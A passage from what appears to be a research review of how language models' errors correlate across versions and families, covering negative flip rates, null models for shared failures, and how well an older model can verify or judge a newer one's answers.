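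Goel and colleagues had checked for difficulty differently, grouping questions by how many models got them right. They found almost the same average similarity in every group, with a small increase for the hardest questions, and concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of their trend. But they averaged over models of all accuracy levels, so the check doesn't show whether similarity still rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty. Jo and colleagues didn't settle this either, because they examined the size of the excess correlation, not how it changes with accuracy.

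### Why a uniform group of models looks independent

Jo and colleagues' second experiment makes the results of their first harder to interpret. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is from the models' answers, and these estimates become inaccurate when the models are too similar.

If a survey covered only five near-copies of one model, and all five failed the same 200 of 1,000 questions, the fitted statistical model would treat those 200 as extremely hard and the other 800 as extremely easy. It would then predict almost every result correctly and find no excess correlation. If the survey also included several different models that could answer many of the 200, those questions would no longer look hard for every model, and the five copies' shared failures would show up as excess correlation.

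Jo and colleagues found this pattern in data where they controlled how similar the models were. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, including 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees. The excess correlation looked like noise when they analysed only the random forests, but it grew as they added other kinds of model. The same happened on HELM when they started with OpenAI's models and added other companies'.

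A developer that compares only its own successive releases has the same problem. Its models may share training data and teacher models, and shared failures that result from this can look as if they were caused by hard questions. Testing other developers' models too makes it easier to distinguish the two causes.

The paper also proves that right and wrong answers alone can't show whether models fail independently without further assumptions. For any pattern of joint failures, there is some null model under which the models are independent. Applied to the table of 1,000 questions, the proof sorts them into four types: those both models get right, those only the older one gets right, those only the newer one gets right, and those both get wrong. Within each type, each model's result is certain, so no correlation remains. This null model fits the data perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the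 models fail on the same questions.

Less extreme versions have the same tendency. Item response theory can give each model several abilities instead of one, such as one for mathematics and another for reading. Jo and colleagues prove that if adding abilities brings the null model ever closer to the data, the unexplained correlations go to zero. When they tried up to 64 abilities on the two leaderboards, the correlations shrank towards zero.

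A further theorem shows why a varied sample helps. If the predictions of two versions of the fitted model differ by at most ε, their estimates of ability and difficulty differ by at most a constant times ε/√h, after adjusting for versions that are mathematically equivalent. Here h measures how much the models and questions vary in the direction where they vary least. When they vary little, h is small and the bound is loose, so very different estimates of question difficulty may fit about equally well.

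### What the dispute has settled

Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose a varied set of models and questions and to decide in advance "what variation should the null be allowed to explain away". They also recommend comparing several reasonable null models and, if the results differ, looking for an understandable reason instead of picking the null model that fits best.

Jo and colleagues followed this advice with their own data by estimating two abilities for each model. On HELM, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely followed overall accuracy. This could mean that the models have no further similarity, or that they are too alike for the data to reveal any. They leave the question open.

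The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that didn't follow accuracy. Strength in different subjects didn't explain the clusters either. The models' origins explained them better, since models from the same contributors, families or development processes tended to fall in the same cluster. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard does contain some real excess similarity. Their finding fits the effects of developer and architecture in Kim and colleagues' regression, though the two analyses use largely the same data.

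The 2025 surveys established that models often choose the same wrong option and that accurate models do so more often, but not that accurate models share more mistakes than question difficulty alone would produce. Jo and colleagues showed that this second claim depends on the null model, but they didn't show that the models are independent. Difficulty in their analysis means difficulty for the models in the sample, so it can include gaps in the web text that all the models learned from, much as Salako and Strigini's isolated software teams could share blind spots from a common textbook.

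A developer who wants an older model to catch a newer one's mistakes will get the same result on a given test whichever null model they choose. If the older model also fails on 120 of the newer model's 200 errors, it covers the other 80, or 40%, whatever the cause of the overlap. The cause matters when the developer chooses a remedy, because a different training recipe might fix a gap in the data but would do less for a question that is hard for any model.

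### Models available in 2026

Both 2025 surveys cover models that developers have since replaced. Chen tested 67 models available in June 2026, from leading models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small downloadable ones. Chen asked whether results for pairs of models can predict the all-wrong rate, rather than how similar the pairs are. The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, and it limits how accurate voting or routing can be.

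On MATH-500, all the models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, an all-wrong rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen compared this with the rate predicted by a Gaussian copula, which gives each model a hidden score on each question and counts the model as wrong if the score falls below a threshold. The copula assumes that the hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution. The predicted all-wrong rate is 2.1% using the average correlation between these scores, 0.78, and 2.3% using a separate correlation for each pair of models.

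The choice of correlation makes a large difference. The ordinary correlation between right and wrong results was only 0.53. Putting that figure into the same formula predicts an all-wrong rate of 0.16%, which makes the actual rate 32 times the prediction instead of about 2.5 times. Chen mistakenly used the ordinary correlation in an earlier version of the analysis and warns others against doing so.

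The excess grew with the number of models. For random pairs there was none, and for all 67 the ratio was 2.5. Chen takes this as evidence for a group of questions that defeat every model. Other tests gave similar results but with even fewer events:

| Test | Models | All-wrong questions | All-wrong rate | Ratio to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 8.3 |
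| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 3.1 |

The all-wrong rate was slightly lower on the harder mathematics test, so the ratio of 8.3 doesn't mean that joint failure was more common there. The correlation between models was also lower, which reduced the prediction and raised the ratio. With the correlation from MATH-500, the ratio would be 3.3.

Small grading errors could change these figures. If ten of the 17 joint failures on MATH-500 were correct answers that the automatic grader rejected, the all-wrong rate would fall to 2.1%. The predicted rate would also fall, because it depends on the same grades, so some of the excess might remain. Checking the 17 problems by hand would be more informative than fitting another statistical model.

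Even if all 17 are genuine, they don't show that the models share training flaws, because a cluster of exceptionally hard questions would also produce the excess. The simple copula assumes that all models share one factor on each question. This factor works like difficulty in item response theory, but it must be normally distributed, and such a cluster would break that assumption. Chen also writes that the strongest models increasingly fail together on open-ended tasks, but the measurements are from one point in time, so they can't show an increase.

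Chen's results suggest that switching developers makes errors only slightly less correlated. In a smaller test of 15 models on a mix of mostly easy benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Question format had a much larger effect. When Chen removed the answer options from some of the graduate-level science questions, the all-wrong rate rose from zero to 13%, and average accuracy on the questions and models common to both versions fell from 66% to 51%. With four options, guessing alone makes a joint failure very unlikely. If 52 models each guessed independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million.

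Five language models graded the answers to the version without options. Both 2025 surveys found that such judges tend to be too generous to models that make mistakes similar to their own. This bias would hide joint failures here, so it can't easily explain why there were more of them.

The leaderboard data in the 2025 surveys and in Jo and colleagues' reanalysis come only from multiple-choice questions, so they probably understate how often large groups of models all fail on questions without answer options. They could also overstate how often models give the same wrong answer, because two models that are both wrong will often match by chance when there are three wrong options, while a question without options allows many different mistakes.

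### Errors in forecasts and estimates

Numerical answers avoid the problem of a short list of options and show whether two models err in the same direction and by how much. But correlations between numerical errors can be misleading.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a yes outcome for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The correlation was then 0.78.

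Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like one forecaster, but the 0.77 correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome, so the errors can correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half the events happen, and two models make forecasts unrelated to each other or to the outcomes. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the errors correlate at 0.74. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.86. The real forecasts did contain information about the outcomes, which cancels part of this effect, so some of the 0.77 may still reflect similar forecasts, but the correlation alone can't show how much.

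The average errors don't have this problem. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. If an older and a newer model are biased in the same direction, averaging their forecasts won't remove the bias.

The same caution applies to the résumé ratings in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The paper defines a model's error as its rating minus a human's, so two models' errors on the same résumé both include the same human rating. Errors correlated at about 0.65 on average across pairs of models.

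Fortuna and Bertalanič handled this better in their study of 15 models and 529 estimation problems. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1. The average errors of two models on the same problem correlated at 0.83. A few problems with extremely large or small answers raised that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. They then removed the part of each error that varied linearly with the size of the true answer. This removes the effect of the models' tendency to guess middling quantities, and most of the correlation that comes from subtracting the same true value from both models' estimates. The remaining errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the measure.

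Difficulty alone can't fully explain this result. It might make every model's error large, but it wouldn't make the errors fall in the same direction. Something else about the problem, such as misleading wording or a figure that is wrong on many web pages, must push the models in one direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič's data don't show what that is.

The shared direction limited how much mixing models could reduce error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the mixed teams had 6.6% lower error than teams of repeated answers from one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than the best single-model team.

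## Comparing a model with its direct successor, question by question

Few pairs in the leaderboard surveys match a model with its direct successor. Comparing such pairs question by question gives a count of negative flips, the questions that only the older model gets right. This count is the most direct evidence on whether an older model could catch a newer one's mistakes.

### Three denominators for the same flips

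Yan and colleagues, who introduced the negative flip rate, divide the number of negative flips by the total number of test questions, as do Xie and colleagues. In the table, that gives 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of questions the older model got right, which gives 80 out of 700, or 11.4%. Dividing the 80 flips by the newer model's 200 errors gives the coverage, 40%.

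The choice of denominator matters most when the older model is weak. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tested two small Microsoft models, Phi 1 and its successor Phi 1.5, on the school mathematics set GSM8K. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. Phi 1.5 failed 59% of the problems that Phi 1 had solved, but these negative flips made up only 2.0% of all problems.

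Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate, which divides the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two models' errors were independent. In the table, this is 80 ÷ 140, or 57%, the same as the ratio of actual to expected coverage. Readers can therefore convert a published flip rate into coverage if the paper also gives the newer model's accuracy.

### Flip rates in real updates

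Echterhoff and colleagues studied older updates, such as Llama 1 to Llama 2. They adapted each model to each task with a small set of extra parameters, then compared the adapted versions. On three tests with right-or-wrong answers, four updates produced negative flips on 2.0% to 11.6% of all questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues, Llama 2 was hardly more accurate than Llama 1 (72.9% against 72.7%), yet 10.3% of all answers changed from right to wrong.

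Updates with larger accuracy gains had fewer negative flips, partly because some older models had few correct answers to lose. Phi 1 answered only 32% of the HellaSwag questions correctly, and 2.5% flipped in the update to Phi 1.5. On a summarisation task, between 33% and 55% of the summaries got worse, but the team counted any drop in a word-overlap score. By that measure, about 50% of summaries would get worse between two equally good models that phrase things differently.

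Echterhoff and colleagues also counted cases where both models are wrong but give different answers, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. Adding these to the negative flips gives the number of the newer model's errors that comparing the two models' answers would expose, which is 80 + 16 = 96 in the earlier example. They wanted this number to be low for the sake of users, but a developer who plans to use the older model as a checker would want it to be high. The training methods that several of these papers propose for reducing negative flips could therefore make the older model less useful as a checker.

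Sheng and Lu provide the broadest set of flip rates. They tested five updates within a model family on six benchmarks, plus the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case. The table shows the share of the older model's correct answers that the newer model got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GPQA (science) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
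|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

The high rates on the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are probably due in part to luck. The models had to pick an option without working through the question, and on MMLU-Pro they were right only 28% to 44% of the time. Some of the older model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which its successor had no particular reason to repeat. The 55% for Mistral on competition mathematics also comes from a weak model, which had solved only 449 of the test's 5,000 problems.

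The next table shows the coverage calculated from these flip rates for the two tests with the most usable results across all five updates. The GSM8K figures are approximate because Sheng and Lu dropped answers that reached the length limit.

| Update | MMLU-Pro: coverage | Expected if independent | GSM8K: coverage | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 16% | 33% | 37% | 82% |
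| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 22% | 42% | 38% | 91% |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 13% | 32% | 41% | 79% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 11% | 28% | 22% | 42% |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | 13% | 29% | 17% | 50% |

In every case, the older model correctly answered between a third and just over half as many of the questions its successor missed as it would have if the two models' errors were independent. The 57% in the invented table of 1,000 questions was slightly high by comparison. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, random guessing would also get about 10% of the newer model's errors right, so Mistral v0.2's 11% is barely above chance.

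Even with the better figures, comparing the two models produces many false alarms. Qwen3 got about 82 GSM8K problems wrong, and Qwen2.5 had solved 31 of them. But Qwen2.5 also failed on about 72 problems that Qwen3 solved. A developer who investigated every disagreement would find more than two false alarms for each Qwen3 error on a problem that Qwen2.5 had solved.

### Ten answers instead of one

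A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If each version answers only once, its result can therefore differ from its predecessor's even if the update changed nothing about that question. Cacioli (2026) asked every question ten times in *Beyond the Mean* to account for this.

The study covers two updates, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, with 500 questions each from physics, law, psychology and economics. For each question, p is the share of a model's answers that were correct. Cacioli used the *reliable change index* from clinical psychology to decide which changes in p were large enough to count. Therapists use this index to judge whether a patient's test score has changed by more than the test's measurement error.

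The calculation starts by estimating how repeatable each model's scores are. Cacioli split the ten answers to every question into two random halves and measured how well the two sets of scores agreed, which gives a reliability r between 0 and 1. The measurement error for one model is then:

error = (standard deviation of p across questions) × √(1 − r)

The errors of the two models combine into the error of a difference, and the index is the change in p divided by that:

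index = (p for the newer model − p for the older model) ÷ √(older model's error² + newer model's error²)

An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the Llama pair, the errors are 0.058 and 0.062, which combine to 0.085. The change in p must exceed 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, which rounds up to two answers in ten.

| Share of all 2,000 questions | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
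|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| *Accuracy* | *37.0% → 38.6%* | *44.9% → 47.7%* |

The small gains in accuracy were thus the net result of much larger changes in both directions. Sheng and Lu found that Llama 3.1 scored 0.6 points lower than Llama 3 on their own sample of MMLU-Pro, so choosing different subjects and asking the questions differently can turn an overall gain into a loss.

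Both models got all ten answers wrong, or both got all ten right, on 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair. Cacioli also reports results without these questions, and the changes there look large, with 47% of the remaining questions improving for Qwen and 39% deteriorating. But a question that the older model always got wrong could stay in this smaller set only if the newer model did something different, so the set is biased towards change. The shares of all 2,000 questions are safer to use. The paper's two sets of figures for Llama are also inconsistent. It reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations among the remaining questions, but the shares in the table correspond to about 220 and 206.

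The index also uses a single noise estimate for all questions, which is too low for questions of medium difficulty. If both Llama versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores over ten attempts would still differ by two or more about half the time, and the index would count that as reliable change. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies with difficulty, though the analysis flagged even more questions when it used separate estimates for different difficulty levels. Large shifts are more convincing, because a shift of at least four answers in ten would happen by chance only about one time in nine, even on a question where both versions have a 50% chance of success. Shifts of that size affected about 15% of all questions in the Llama update and 24% in the Qwen update.

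The paper's permutation test randomly swaps the labels "older" and "newer" and recounts the improvements and deteriorations. For Qwen, the 306 improvements exceeded the test's threshold of 299, and the 254 deteriorations did not. Swapping the labels turns an improvement into a deterioration but leaves the total number of changed questions the same, so the test can show only whether the changes lean in one direction, not whether the deteriorations were noise. Improvements and deteriorations can't both exceed the threshold, because it is just over half of Qwen's 560 changed questions. With about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations against a threshold of 229, the Llama update shows no clear lean either way.

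Some of the movement is regression to the mean. Among the questions left after the exclusions, Llama 3 had answered 187 correctly at least 80% of the time. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 of these and better on none, which is unsurprising because there was little room to improve. Of the 454 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly least often, 163 improved and none got worse.

Cacioli argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because the two families got worse in different subjects. In physics, Llama 3.1 improved on only two questions for every three it got worse on, though it gained in the other subjects. Qwen 3 gained in physics but declined in law, where it improved on four questions for every five it got worse on. The changes on individual questions were also almost unrelated between the families, with a correlation of 0.11 across the 431 questions in both analyses. If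 every update simply extended a model's success from easier to harder questions, the two families should have improved on more of the same ones.

Scoring a single answer per question was a rough guide to these changes. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with scores based on one answer per model, generated by choosing the most probable word at each step. The single-answer method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over ten attempts. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the index flagged. Single answers make coverage unreliable too, because an older model that solves a problem in three attempts out of ten will catch the newer model's mistake only some of the time. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would be enough to make the scores fairly reliable.

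### How much changes when a developer trains the same model twice

Asking one model the same question ten times measures the randomness in its answers, but not the randomness in its training. Counting the flips between two models trained separately with the same recipe gives a baseline that includes both. Only a larger number of flips between a model and its successor is evidence that the new recipe had an effect.

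Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, and the 10.4% disagreement between them means about 5.2% negative flips in either direction. Retraining the smaller ResNet-18 produced 6.4% negative flips, while replacing it with the larger ResNet-50 produced only 4.9%, because the larger network made fewer errors overall.

The paper's figures also compare an older model with a second copy of the newer one, which is the comparison that matters most when choosing a checker. ResNet-152 misclassified 21.7% of images. A second copy, trained separately, classified about 24% of those images correctly, while AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, classified about 14% correctly. In this case, training the new model twice would have produced a better checker than keeping the old one.

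Text classifiers had a similar noise floor. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on seven tasks. Changing only the random seed for fine-tuning caused 4.3% negative flips on average, while upgrading to a version of BERT with three times as many parameters caused 4.6%. Nearly all the flips seen after the upgrade could therefore have appeared without it. The retrained copies all started from the same pretrained parameters, so training the whole model again might have caused even more flips.

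The kinds of input a model fails on can even depend on chance. Xie and colleagues wrote 500 test cases for each of several language skills, such as recognising that a sentence keeps its meaning when a synonym replaces an adjective. The older BERT model made no errors on the synonym test. Five copies of the larger model, which differed only in their seeds, failed 77% of the cases on average. On a test with paraphrases, they failed 63% on average. The standard deviation there was 43 percentage points because each copy tended to pass or fail nearly the whole test. These failures fit the definition of a blind spot, but a different seed could have removed them.

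This weakens Cacioli's argument from subjects. Llama 3.1's losses in physics and Qwen 3's losses in law may come from their new training data, but a second model trained the same way might have done worse in different subjects. Neither Cacioli nor Sheng and Lu could check this, because they compared released models and each developer had released only one version. Their flip rates therefore combine the effect of the new training recipe with an unknown amount of chance.

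Changing the range of the training data can make two models' errors differ more than chance alone does. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per category, the older classifier was right on about 17% of the newer one's errors. When they instead doubled the number of categories, it was right on 34% of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because a classifier with 1,000 categories can make mistakes that are impossible for one with 500. Still, the result fits what software reliability theory suggests about changing the kind of training data.

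### Predicting flips and falling back to the older model

If a developer could tell in advance which inputs an update had made worse, the older model could answer those and the newer one the rest. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could identify these inputs, called negative flips, without an answer key. They rated each signal by the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen negative flip than to a randomly chosen question that didn't flip. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

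Among questions the older model had answered correctly, low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores between 0.74 and 0.84. It was a weaker predictor on GSM8K, with scores between 0.54 and 0.68, and was close to chance on the HumanEval programming test, with scores between 0.44 and 0.64. Many negative flips in mathematics and code were therefore on problems that the older model had solved with no sign of low confidence.

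The newer model's own confidence was the best of the ordinary signals for multiple-choice questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On the harder mathematics test and on code, comparing the two models often helped. For example, the risk estimate can use how much more probability the newer model assigns to its own output than the older model does. Sheng and Lu suggest that a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, which confidence captures well, whereas a fluent program written with high confidence can fail because of a single line. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

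These scores come from questions that the older model got right, and finding those requires an answer key. On all MMLU-Pro questions, the score for the newer model's confidence dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63, because confidence is also low on the many questions that both models get wrong. A measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities for the answer options scored higher, at 0.67 to 0.77. So the older model added information about the newer model's mistakes that the newer model's confidence lacked. But the two models also disagree wherever the update fixed an error.

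Sheng and Lu then tested the fallback by sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the older model, and they highlighted three cases. Choosing 10% of inputs at random would catch about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and test | Flips caught by comparing the models | Flips caught by the newer model's confidence | Change in accuracy when comparing the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
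| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

In the first two cases, the signals caught flips at two or three times the random rate, but this was not enough to raise accuracy because the older model also brought back errors that the update had fixed. Only the Gemma case shows a clear gain, and it is small in absolute terms. The fallback repaired five of the 17 negative flips, and the net gain was about three programs across HumanEval's 164 problems. Sheng and Lu chose the signal for each case after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance should expect smaller benefits.

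### From single questions to kinds of failure

The models in these two 2026 studies have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and they answered without the separate reasoning phase that leading models now use. The newest, Qwen3, dates from April 2025. A stronger model would be at the ceiling on many more of these questions, and wrong answer keys would make up more of its apparent errors, so its flip rates could be quite different. Sheng and Lu needed the models' internal probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely reveal in full. Cacioli's method needs only repeated answers and would work on any model the public can query.

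Some researchers study recurring kinds of failure in larger models instead of single questions. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for a model's weaknesses. It starts from existing benchmark questions, and another language model writes new ones, using web search and a Python interpreter to establish the right answers. The search alternates between topics it hasn't tried yet and small variations on questions the model has already got wrong. The program then groups the failures by subject and type of error, and a language model describes what each group has in common. For Llama 3.1 8B, this produced 19 groups, compared with four from the benchmark questions alone.

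Huang and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of the Mistral and GPT models and mapped the links between similar failures across versions. Some groups of failures persist from version to version in altered form, while others are isolated. In the newer models, failures form fewer and tighter groups, often in narrow scientific topics such as hyperfine splitting, a tiny separation between energy levels in atoms.

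On this evidence, newer models keep some old weaknesses and have more specialised ones elsewhere, but the map doesn't measure how many errors an older model would catch. The program adapts its questions to the model it is testing, so different versions get different questions. A group of failures that appears only for the newest GPT model may be a new weakness, or earlier versions may have had it too, on a topic where the search never tested them. Asking every version all the questions found for any of them would show which is true. Many failures also belong to no recognisable kind. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure, between 32% and 51% of the test cases fell outside every group.

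Another way to isolate lasting weaknesses is to help a model and see what it still can't solve. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3, two models from the following generation (Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick), and two versions of Claude 3.7. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini looked up the correct answer and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model could then try again, for up to ten attempts. All the models stopped improving before they had solved everything the feedback should have let them solve.

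Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find that different models were stuck on different questions after ten rounds of hints. The procedure removes most careless slips, so one might expect the remaining questions to be hard for any model. The finding suggests that one Llama generation might solve questions that the next cannot, although being stuck after ten rounds of hints is a much stricter condition than an ordinary error. The sets of unsolved questions can also be very small. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3%, which leaves only eight problems to compare with another model's failures.

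## Tests of one model checking another

In the fallback experiments, the older model had to answer in place of the newer one. A checker has an easier task because it only has to detect that an answer is wrong, which it can do without producing the right one.

### Detecting an error without knowing the answer

Suppose the developer in the example of 1,000 questions flags every question on which the older and newer models disagree, and the models give the same wrong answer on 72 of their 120 shared errors. That rate of 60% matches the average on HELM in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

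| Outcome | Questions | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 620 | No |
| Only the newer model right | 180 | Yes, a false alarm |
| Only the older model right | 80 | Yes, a real error |
| Both wrong, different answers | 48 | Yes, a real error |
| Both wrong, same answer | 72 | No |

The developer gets 308 flags, and 128 of them point to real errors by the newer model. The detection rate is therefore 64% (128 of 200), although coverage is still only 40% (80 of 200). The older model exposes the other 48 detected errors but can't correct them, so someone else has to find the right answer.

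Of the flags, 42% are correct, which is about twice the rate expected from picking 308 questions at random, which would find about 62 errors. Checking every flag would still miss the 72 matching errors.

### Answering afresh and judging a shown answer

The older model in this example answers every question itself, without seeing the newer model's answer. Kim and colleagues studied judges that work this way. They took each company's most accurate model on HELM and graded the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

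Such a judge marks wrong answers as correct when they match its own, and marks correct answers as wrong when it got the question wrong. In the example, the older model would accept 620 + 72 = 692 of the newer model's answers, giving it a score of 69.2% instead of the true 80%. It would mark all 180 of the newer model's improvements as mistakes. The older model's own answers would score 100% against this key, so the upgrade would look like a decline. Kim and colleagues compared models by accuracy and company, not by age, but newer models are usually more accurate. They recommend measuring the error for each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers.

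Many checkers see the proposed answer, often with the reasoning behind it, and decide whether the answer is right. This can be easier than solving the problem. For instance, checking a solution to an equation may only require substituting it back in. But a plausible wrong answer can mislead the checker.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that handle images, using questions about medical pictures. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. Every model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors. The odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors, after the researchers adjusted for lenient checkers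 and for errors that fool most models.

Hiding the proposed answer did not fix this, because a model that answered again without seeing its earlier wrong answer repeated that error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. A narrower test worked better. When the two attempts disagreed, the researchers turned the disagreement into a single visual question, such as which side of the body a finding is on, and a fresh session of the model answered it without seeing either attempt. This revoked 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones. Medical images are an unfavourable case, since models accepted far fewer wrong answers on general image benchmarks.

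Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that language models checking a solution tend to work out their own and compare the two. On hard problems, when a checker rejected a correct answer, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39% of the time.

A model can find errors in its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons: repeated attempts can reveal a specific point of disagreement, and a checker can concentrate on one claim and look up a source or redo a calculation to test it. An older model with a search engine and a calculator might therefore catch errors that it would miss if it relied on memory. Shared blind spots can still persist if the checker never examines the relevant claim or the evidence can't settle it.

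### How much a checker improves the answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge. The models acted both as solvers, which answer the questions, and as verifiers, which accept or reject the answers. The study's main measure is *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

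Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. In the example, the older model is the verifier and accepts the 692 answers that match its own, of which 620 (89.6%) are correct. The newer model, the solver, has an accuracy of 80%, so the verifier gain is 9.6 points.

Lu and colleagues treat this as an upper limit. If the newer model gives the same answer every time, asking it again changes nothing. In a test of 144 solver–verifier pairs, those with a higher verifier gain improved more when the solver could retry. Verifier gain predicted the improvement more accurately with ten attempts than with three.

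Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose written solutions resembled their own. Among verifiers and solvers from different families, the gain was smaller when their solutions were more similar.

Part of this ordering may come from the measure itself. Verifier gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points from checking itself. When the same model checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker and have more errors to remove. Some models also check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model has less to add. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek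 models' answers, but in 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The study doesn't sort pairs by release date. It counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, so its cross-family average combines pairs in which a model checks its successor with pairs from unrelated developers. The average therefore can't show whether checking a successor is more like checking a model from the same family or one from an unrelated developer. The former seems more likely, since Qwen2.5 helped write and select Qwen3's training data.

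Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with factual questions, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. An older model is therefore a more promising verifier for calculations than for facts it never learned.

### Similar models get better marks

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade written answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The judges had no answer key. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to each judge.

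All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, but more similar models also tended to be more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The adjustment for accuracy is approximate because it relies on multiple-choice scores, which don't measure how many of a model's written answers were right.

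A successor is usually both more accurate than its predecessor and similar to it. The older model might therefore underrate the successor for the reason Kim and colleagues found, or overrate it for the reason Goel and colleagues found. Neither study measured the net effect for direct successors.

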